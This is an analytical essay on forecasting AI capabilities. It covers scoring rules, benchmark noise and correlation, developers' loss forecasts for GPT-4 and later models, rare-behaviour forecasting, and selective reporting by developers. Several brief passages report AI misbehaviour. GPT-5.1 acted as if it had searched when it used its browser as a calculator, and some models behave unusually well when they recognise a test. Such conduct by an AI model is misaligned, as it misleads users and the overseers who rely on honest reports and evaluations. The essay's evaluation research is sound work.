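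Forecasting 20 benchmarks for each release does not provide 20 independent predictions, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for ten benchmarks and 156 models, but both papers use scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent.

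Correlation between results can make a track record much less informative. If *n* results all have correlation *r* with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. For 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, that is about 1.25. A forecaster who got all 20 right may have correctly predicted only that the model would be strong. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves that in the extreme case where events are copies of one another, no contest design can reliably find the best forecaster, however many events it includes.

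The figure of 1.25 is probably too pessimistic. Part of the correlation arises because newer models do better at everything, and a forecaster who follows the trend has already allowed for that. The correlation that matters is between her errors. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the main factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. Zhu had registered a prediction that it would drop by at least 15 points, and reported the 14.9-point drop as a failed prediction. The uncertainty range for the drop includes zero. But even if errors correlate at only 0.3, 20 benchmarks count as about three independent results.

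Scorekeepers can therefore average a forecaster's scores within each release and count releases instead of benchmarks, though this leaves a much shorter record. They can also choose questions that the general trend doesn't settle. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats capability as a single number but cites an analysis that found a second dimension, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which is common in Claude models. A forecast of the gap between a model's coding and vision scores would test whether the forecaster knows more than that the model will be strong.

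### Noise, ceilings and missing models

A benchmark score is uncertain because repeated runs give different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make outputs repeatable, didn't remove the variation. The models tested were openly available and weaker than frontier models, but *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs of GPT-5.4 on a different agent test.

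Noise of this size can decide whether a forecast is right. Northfield's model averaged 73.8 over three runs, and Ann's forecast needed at least 75.0. If 73.8 is the model's true long-run average and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a single run had about a one in five chance of reaching 75.0, while the average of three runs had less than a one in ten chance. Because of this noise, even a forecaster who knew the long-run average would need an 80 percent interval nearly four points wide for a single run.

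Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run-to-run noise from the noise that comes from which questions were drawn. Averaging over more runs reduces only the first kind, and the extra runs can be expensive, especially for agent tests. Only run-to-run noise matters for a forecast about 200 named tasks, but the choice of tasks also matters for a claim about programming ability in general. Wang's formula for the combined error, the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, gives about three percentage points for a single run at 74 percent on 200 tasks.

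Scores near 100 percent can also make predictions too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models. If the current model scores 97 percent, a forecast that the next will exceed 95 is almost sure to succeed, which improves the forecaster's record without showing skill. Comparing the forecaster with a baseline reveals this, because the baseline succeeds just as easily.

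Near a benchmark's ceiling, the choice of scale can change who wins. Suppose the model scores 99 percent, Ann predicted 90 to 98, and Ben predicted 80 to 99.5. In percentage points, Ann's interval score is 8 + 10 × 1 = 18 and Ben's is 19.5, so Ann wins. A scorer could equally well measure error rates on a logarithmic scale, where every halving counts the same. The model made half as many errors as Ann's most optimistic figure allowed, so she now scores 8.5 against Ben's 3.7, and Ben wins. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows the same kind of reversal for wind forecasts when the scale changes from wind speed to power, and proves that changing the scale never reverses the log score's ranking of two full probability distributions. People who use interval scores therefore have to fix the scale in advance.

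Voided forecasts affect scores less visibly. Suppose a company's next model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of passing a test, or ordinary, with a 30 percent chance. Its overall chance of passing is 60 percent. If the company releases every ordinary model but keeps half of the strong ones in-house, only 50 percent of released models pass. If forecasts about unreleased models are void, the forecast with the best expected score is therefore 50 percent. A perfectly calibrated record would then understate what the company's models can do, which matters to anyone worried about internal use. An evaluator could correct this by testing the withheld models as well, but that requires the company's cooperation. Without it, a scorekeeper can at least publish the number of voided forecasts next to the average score.

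### Contests with one winner

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about their expected score, and many care more about finishing first. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she reports 95 percent instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning is 80 percent.

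Contestants do behave like this. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the data science site Kaggle, who modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster can also gain by reporting more moderate probabilities than she believes, however many events there are. MacKay did something similar while leading his department's 2010 tournament. He won by 0.002 over a colleague who had been copying the bookmakers' odds, and later judged that he had probably been lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) reports simulations in which the winner of a large tournament was often not among the most accurate forecasters, even though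 nobody was gaming the rules.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always make honesty the best strategy. They propose a lottery instead. Each of *n* contestants starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the others' average. In the example above, the forecaster who honestly reports 80 percent expects to win 50.5 percent of the time, and reporting 95 percent would lower that to 49.4 percent. The drawback is that accuracy barely affects who wins. A variant holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. It finds the best forecaster in the long run, but it depends on the events being independent, and benchmark scores for the same model are not independent.

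Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) know of no meaningful competition that has used such lotteries. *WOMAC*, their paper, proposes scoring each forecaster against the best combination of the other forecasters' predictions, calculated after the results are known, instead of against the raw outcomes. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted later performance better than the usual scores did. However, the researchers couldn't fully analyse the incentives this method creates. With only a few independent releases to learn from, the best combination might also mostly reflect luck.

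The simplest way to remove the incentive to finish first is to have no winner. An organiser can publish everyone's scores, or pay everyone in proportion to them. Witkowski and colleagues explain that few organisers do this because many small payments are a nuisance to make and a single large prize attracts far more attention. A public ranking can also bring the incentive back, even without prize money.

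### Forecasters who can change the result

The theory of proper scoring also assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. The assumption holds for weather forecasts, but a developer predicting its own model's score can do a lot to change that score.

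By the derivation above, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for an event with a 70 percent chance and 0.05 for one with a 95 percent chance. A forecaster who can change *p* can therefore improve her score by making the outcome more predictable. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper rules can give experts this kind of incentive to manipulate the world.

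Changing the elicitation is probably the easiest way for a developer to steer a result toward its own forecast. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 percent of tasks with one attempt and 52.9 percent with five. A developer that had forecast "above 50 percent" could reach that score by allowing more attempts, unless the record fixed how many were allowed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that unmeasured variation in prompts and scoring models gives developers similar freedom. A developer can also train further on tasks like those in the test, or stop training once the score is inside the predicted range. If the forecast has a deadline, the developer can void it by releasing the model a day late.

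Scoring raises a safety concern when a company predicts that its own model will lack a dangerous capability. Suppose Northfield registers a 90 percent probability that its model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If its testers find nothing, Northfield scores 0.01, and if they get the model to carry out the attack, it scores 0.81, where lower is better. A company that cares about its forecasting record therefore has a reason to test less thoroughly.

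Influence can also be well meant. If a company forecasts that its model will probably deceive its testers, and staff respond by changing the training so that it doesn't, the forecast was useful but scores badly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, looked for scoring rules that encourage forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them. When a forecast has limited influence on a yes-or-no event, such rules can come as close to this goal as desired. This is impossible for more than two outcomes, so the result doesn't extend to a forecast spread over the many possible scores on a benchmark.

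A developer could instead make a separate forecast for each course of action, such as a shorter or a longer training run, and be scored only on the forecast for the one it takes. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a proof that such forecasts are reliably honest if the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among all the options, and no company will choose an expensive training run at random. The paper proposes scoring several competing predictors against one another. If they all have the same information, a predictor that makes the outcome easier to predict helps its rivals equally, so it gains no advantage. For an unreleased model, the predictors would have to be teams inside the company.

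A more practical option is to take some control away from the developer. An outside evaluator can run the test with a setup fixed in the record, although outsiders may get less out of a model than its developer could, so the score may be too low. The developer still controls training decisions and the release date, whatever the record specifies. Readers can reasonably treat a developer's forecast of its own model as partly a statement of intent, and scorekeepers can list such forecasts separately from those of people who had no control over the model.

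## Developers' forecasts of their own models

A developer can influence the result it predicts, but it also has information that nobody else has, especially the results of smaller models trained in the same way. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI used such results to predict its final pretraining loss and its performance on part of a programming test. Outside researchers who tried to predict GPT-4's performance had to work from published scores.

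### GPT-4's loss

OpenAI had a practical reason to forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that extensive tuning isn't feasible on a training run of that size, so the company wanted methods that behave predictably at every scale. It trained small models with the same methodology, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a formula to their losses:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

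Here *L* is the final loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing power grows. The last term, *c*, is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because text is never fully predictable. For example, even a perfect model couldn't predict with certainty what name a programmer will choose for the next variable.

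Leaving out *c* can make a forecast over such a long distance badly wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.2, *b* is −0.2, *c* is 0.7, and the large model's computing power counts as 1. The formula gives a loss of 2.70 at 1/100,000 of that computing power, 1.96 at 1/10,000, and 0.90 for the large model itself. Someone who ignored *c* and drew a simple power law through the two small models would predict 0.55 for the large one, which no model could reach because the floor is 0.70.

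OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on internal code kept out of the training data, and reported that its formula predicted the loss with high accuracy.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The report doesn't disclose GPT-4's size, computing power or training data, the test text was private, and the results chart shows computing power only relative to GPT-4. There is no dated copy of the forecast, and nobody can score it because OpenAI gave no range or probability. The claim is believable mainly because earlier published research had found similar power laws.

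### GPT-4's programming score

A loss figure doesn't reveal what a model can do, so OpenAI also made forecasts for HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each ask for a short function in the programming language Python. According to the report, it registered these forecasts before training finished and used only information available before training began. The small models this time had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computing power. The formula was

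−average of log(pass rate) = α*C*^−*k*

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and *k* are positive constants. A problem that a model solves half the time contributes 0.69 to the average, while one that it solves 1 percent of the time contributes 4.6. A problem that it never solves would make the average infinite.

OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one charted in the report, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

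The forecast for GPT-4 was of the average negative natural logarithm of its pass rates on individual HumanEval problems. Even a perfect forecast of this measure would not have determined the model's published HumanEval score, which was 67 percent. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average pass rate is 50 percent and the measure is 0.69. If it solves one 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the average pass rate is still 50 percent, but the measure is 1.20.

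The omitted problems are a more serious limitation for safety. The method works only on problems that small models occasionally solve, so it can't cover problems that only the large model can solve. Worries about new dangerous capabilities are usually about problems of that kind.

A trend in small models can also lead to a wrong forecast for a larger one. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads the odds and outcome of a bet and has to judge whether taking it was a good decision. The correct answer depends only on the odds. Performance had declined as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI didn't report a forecast for this task, but anyone extrapolating the trend would have predicted a low score.

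OpenAI planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". No frontier developer appears to have published such a register since. Developers may well keep registers internally, but outsiders can't see how many of those forecasts failed. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a successful forecast of a test score, but Meta published the forecast together with the result.

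### Why loss is easier to predict than test scores

Loss changes smoothly partly because a model gets partial credit for every word. If it raises the probability of the correct next word from 10 to 20 percent, its loss improves, even though its best guess may still be wrong. Most tests give credit only for a correct final answer. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. Steady progress on the steps then looks like a sudden jump in the score. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 12 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent at 95 percent per step and 82 percent at 99 percent.

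Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that each step in turning a model's raw probabilities into a test score weakens the relationship with computing power, mainly because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent and three wrong answers 20 percent each, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 45 percent but one of the wrong answers 50 percent, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer is lower. To forecast the score, a developer has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and these change much less regularly than the probability of the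 right answer.

Meta forecast Llama 3's score on a set of school science questions in two stages. Its researchers first used small models to predict the large model's loss on the correct answers. Then they converted the predicted loss into a score, using the relationship between loss and accuracy in models they already had, including older ones. The forecast extrapolated across about four orders of magnitude in computing power and was slightly too low. The second stage works only if existing models cover enough of the range between failure and success to show how accuracy changes with loss.

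A forecast of loss holds only while the training recipe stays the same. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They couldn't fairly compare losses between models trained on different data, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks, which made their results noisier. Their models were tiny by frontier standards, so the exact factors may not apply to frontier models. But a developer that improves its data between the small runs and the large one has changed something its forecasting formula assumes is constant.

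### OpenAI's losses in 2026

For more than three years after the GPT-4 report, outsiders knew little about how frontier models' losses were changing. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published figures going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he judged that shared safety measures were more urgent.

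The figures are log-perplexities. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The log-perplexity is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

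According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average of the probability assigned to the correct token was therefore about 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the later model. These small changes accompanied very large differences in what the models could do.

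In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fitted two joined straight lines. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. A forecast registered in January 2026 that assumed the earlier trend would continue would have greatly underestimated the drop by the autumn.

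This doesn't mean that the GPT-4 formula had failed, because that formula relates loss to computing power under a fixed recipe, whereas METR's lines relate loss to dates. In the invented example above, using ten times the large model's computing power lowers the loss by 0.074, and another factor of ten lowers it by only 0.047. If computing power grows by a constant factor each year and nothing else changes, loss should fall more and more slowly. A speed-up means that computing power grew faster, the recipe improved, or both. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

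gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, as the product of two years of research. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certainly true, only that any alternative has to be more convincing.

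Log-perplexity should fall by about 0.08 in the next six months if the new rate continues, or by about 0.01 if OpenAI has mostly been catching up and the old rate returns. Someone could register both forecasts today, but only OpenAI could resolve them, because the test text comes from its own codebase.

The bend may also be partly an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The post's author doubts that this explains the bend. He also mentions a concern that GPT-4o and GPT-4 use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If one tokenizer divides a passage into 100 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, the total loss is 90. If another tokenizer divides the same passage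 into 90 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 1.00. The model appears worse, even though it predicts the passage equally well, unless somebody corrects for the change.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of pretraining advances like the one in mathematics could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and that people should expect "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. At METR's faster rate, OpenAI would reach that range about five to six months after a model at 0.76.

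That statement has a date and a number but isn't a complete forecast, because "conceivably" could mean 5 percent or 50 percent and almost any impressive new ability could count as transformative. OpenAI also described the link between 0.76 and mathematics after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI could check its understanding by naming tests that a model at 0.70 should pass and a model at 0.76 should fail.

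### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is useful for this because developers can estimate it before starting a training run, so they would know in advance if a planned model was likely to cross a limit.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objected to relying on it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists his three reasons. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs.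 Developers can also change the loss figure by changing how they train the model or format the test. Finally, a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan supported the first objection with losses and scores on a capability index called AECI, which oaoage reproduces. Higher index scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
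|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ by 0.028 in loss and 10 points in score. A forecaster extrapolating from those differences would have expected o3, given its loss, to score less than one point above GPT-4o, but it scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

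These examples are strong evidence against using loss alone to forecast a finished model. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later stages. A forecaster in 2023 could have predicted GPT-5.2's loss almost perfectly without knowing what the model would be able to do.

The examples are weaker evidence against using loss as one measure among several, and Pachocki's proposal already included other measurements. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover more of what matters, but developers have no published formula for predicting them from small models. The two companies' losses aren't directly comparable, because each company measures loss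 on its own code. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the curves can be compared.

### An index and a safety margin

Google DeepMind tracks its progress with an internal capability index, which should start rising faster if AI is greatly speeding up the company's research. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the index had risen at a steady rate, but that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google credited the extra gain to more computing power and organisational investment. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development is not significantly accelerating overall.

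That explanation may be correct, but Google gave it after seeing the score. The old trend works as a baseline forecast, and Argon beat it. To test the explanation, Google could have registered a second forecast that took the planned computing power and investment into account. If Argon's score had matched that forecast, the case for "no acceleration" would be much stronger. Google would also have needed to decide beforehand how far above the trend a model must score to count as evidence of acceleration. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the index's full data.

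A developer needs to know how close a model is to a dangerous capability threshold and how much further it can safely scale the model up. Anthropic's early safety policy used a sixfold scaling buffer, meant to ensure that its tests gave a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. In 2024 the company admitted that it couldn't make confident predictions across that margin.

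OpenAI had extrapolated GPT-4's loss across a 10,000-fold gap in computing power, and a competent team could probably predict loss closely across a sixfold gap. In the invented formula above, six times more computing power lowers the loss from 0.90 to 0.84. But Anthropic needed to know whether a model at 0.84 could do something dangerous that a model at 0.90 couldn't, and that can't be calculated from a loss formula. Anthropic fixed its buffer in advance and made it public, which is a strength, but outsiders couldn't check whether six was the right number, and Anthropic said it couldn't either.

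### Forecasts from hired forecasters

A developer can also pay outsiders to forecast. For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind team commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, to predict when models would reach particular levels on the team's tests. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could spread and sustain itself without human help) and self-reasoning (whether it could reason about and modify itself). The team ran them on the company's Gemini 1.0 models and found no strong dangerous capabilities, but found early warning signs.

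This arrangement avoids several problems with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. The forecasters didn't train the models, so they couldn't influence the results. They predicted performance on defined tests, and DeepMind published their forecasts while the outcomes were still years away, so readers don't have to take the company's word that the forecasts came first.

Resolving the forecasts is harder because somebody has to run the same tests on later models with comparable elicitation, and DeepMind controls both its unreleased models and parts of the test material. Developers also tend to replace old tests with harder ones as models improve, which leaves the old forecasts unresolved. There seems to be no complete public record of how these forecasts turned out. DeepMind could have prevented this by committing to rerun the original tests on each new flagship model.

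Hired forecasters know little more than the public if the developer shows them only past scores. Seeing plans for the next training run should improve their forecasts, but readers then need to know what the forecasters saw.

### Forecasting behaviour before release

Some behaviours are so rare that ordinary testing will almost certainly miss them. Suppose a model gives harmful help in one of every million conversations. A test with 1,000 conversations has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a case, but 100 million conversations after release would produce about 100 cases.

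In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast rare unwanted behaviours. For each prompt in a small test set, they estimated the probability *p* that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be tiny, but it varies between prompts, and the worst prompts account for much of the risk. The researchers converted each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the highest score rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

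An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically triggers the behaviour with a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 prompts with a probability of one in 100,000. Then −log *p*, where *p* is the probability, has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 1.2. If the pattern holds, it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, and reaches 6.7 at a million prompts. The worst prompt would then trigger the behaviour about once in 800 attempts. A developer could make this forecast from a test in which the behaviour never appeared.

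The researchers fitted their forecasts to small samples and checked them against much larger ones. The method could predict behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis in samples with up to 1,000 times as many prompts. This is a fairer test than fitting a curve to all the data, but the researchers ran the larger samples themselves, so the test only simulated a release. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test set contains. People who deliberately search for a weakness will find prompts that trigger these behaviours faster than the method predicts.

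OpenAI has tried to make the prompts more realistic. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details, and having a newer model write the next reply. Because the conversations are real, the model is less likely to recognise a test and behave unusually well. Among other things, the tests showed that GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information.

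Rates from such tests are close to being forecasts. When OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had roughly halved its predecessor's rate of flags in simulated coding tasks, it could have added a prediction for real use, such as an 80 percent interval of 0.4 to 0.7 times the predecessor's rate in the first month. The company already monitors its coding agents, so it could compute the actual ratio a month later and publish it whatever the result. Outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI's count of the flags. They would also need to know that the monitoring hadn't changed, because a less sensitive monitor would make the new model look better behaved.

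## Choosing evaluations after seeing the results

OpenAI could count the flags in several ways and publish only the most flattering count, and nobody outside the company would know. Most figures in a system card have the same weakness. A developer runs many tests on many versions of a model and sees all the results before deciding what to publish, so it can give a false impression even if every number it publishes is accurate. It also has a motive to do so, because good scores attract customers and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when making major release decisions.

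Selective reporting, or choosing evaluations after seeing the results, damages forecasting records. A developer that chooses which results to publish decides which of other people's forecasts anyone can resolve. It can also leave its own failed forecasts unreported.

### What a developer can choose

The simplest method is to choose which benchmarks to publish. Suppose Northfield, the invented company from Ann's forecast, tests its new model on 20 benchmarks, and the scores differ from the trend only by chance, independently on each benchmark. If Northfield publishes only the best eight, they will lie 0.93 standard deviations above the trend on average. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the model would be on trend would usually look too pessimistic on all eight.

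Developers report different benchmarks from one release to the next, which leaves plenty of room to choose evaluations after seeing the results. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected 231 benchmarks from the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. Even the most common, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in under half of the announcements. Developers also disagreed about what a benchmark measured. Only 53.7 percent of the announcements that included LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of coding, while others listed it under reasoning or even "cost-efficient intelligence".

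A forecaster who relies on the announcement to resolve a prediction will often find no score there. Missing scores don't prove that developers hid bad ones, because many of the benchmarks were new, some models produce images or sound rather than text, and the researchers excluded system cards, which often contain more results.

A developer can also choose which version of a model to evaluate. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and submitted one of them, Maverick, to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Meta had tuned the submitted version for conversational style, and that it differed substantially from the public version. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by the Arena's operators that Meta should have made this clearer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Meta's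 former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If one version scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics and another does the reverse, a developer could report 80 for both even though neither version achieved both scores.

Sometimes readers can't tell which version of a model a score belongs to. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results and six compare versions, but none offers a public way to confirm that a result belongs to the model now in use. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to a series of different systems over nineteen months.

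Developers have just as much freedom in choosing the test setup. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research from 2024 in which outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported. Safety results depend on the setup too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks in four configurations. In one of its checks, a configuration that splits a task into pieces and combines the answers shifted the measured result by 5.6 percentage points. Readers often can't find out which setup a developer used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and listed elicitation conditions among the details that developers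 needed to document better.

A comparison with an older model depends on which of that model's scores is used. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used scores from the latest versions of older models, which may differ slightly from the scores it published when those models launched. Someone who forecasts "half the error rate of its predecessor" has to specify which of the predecessor's figures counts.

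A company can also select which of its past predictions to publish. Suppose it makes 20 yes-or-no forecasts, each with an even chance of success, and ten succeed. If it publishes only eight of the successes, its published record is perfect. A reader who thought those eight were the only forecasts would calculate a one in 256 chance of getting them all right by guessing. But anyone who guesses 20 times has an 87 percent chance of at least eight successes. Sealing the forecasts in advance doesn't prevent this if the company can decide which ones to open.

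### Meta's 27 private versions

Every measured score is the true level plus some luck, so picking the highest score tends to favor good luck. If several versions are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score exceeds the true level by an average of 0.56 standard errors for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. In the earlier example, Northfield's model had a true average of 73.8 on CodeTrial, and single runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 27 runs would average 76.8, and at least one run would almost certainly reach the 75.0 that Ann predicted.

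*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could select scores in this way on Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of comparisons. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted the unreleased versions that each developer was testing privately on the site. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 (43 including its entries on a separate leaderboard for images), ten from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from universities.

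"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulation in which picking the best of 20 versions raised a model's score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points from ten. In a test on Chatbot Arena itself, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this conflict of interest.

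LMArena, the Arena's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for.

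Much of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical reply to the simulation, separates luck from real differences between versions and argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best version. This is a fair point. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of ten points and the measurement error is also ten. The best of 27 will appear about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will be real and half luck. A developer that releases this version is therefore releasing a better model, at least at winning Arena votes.

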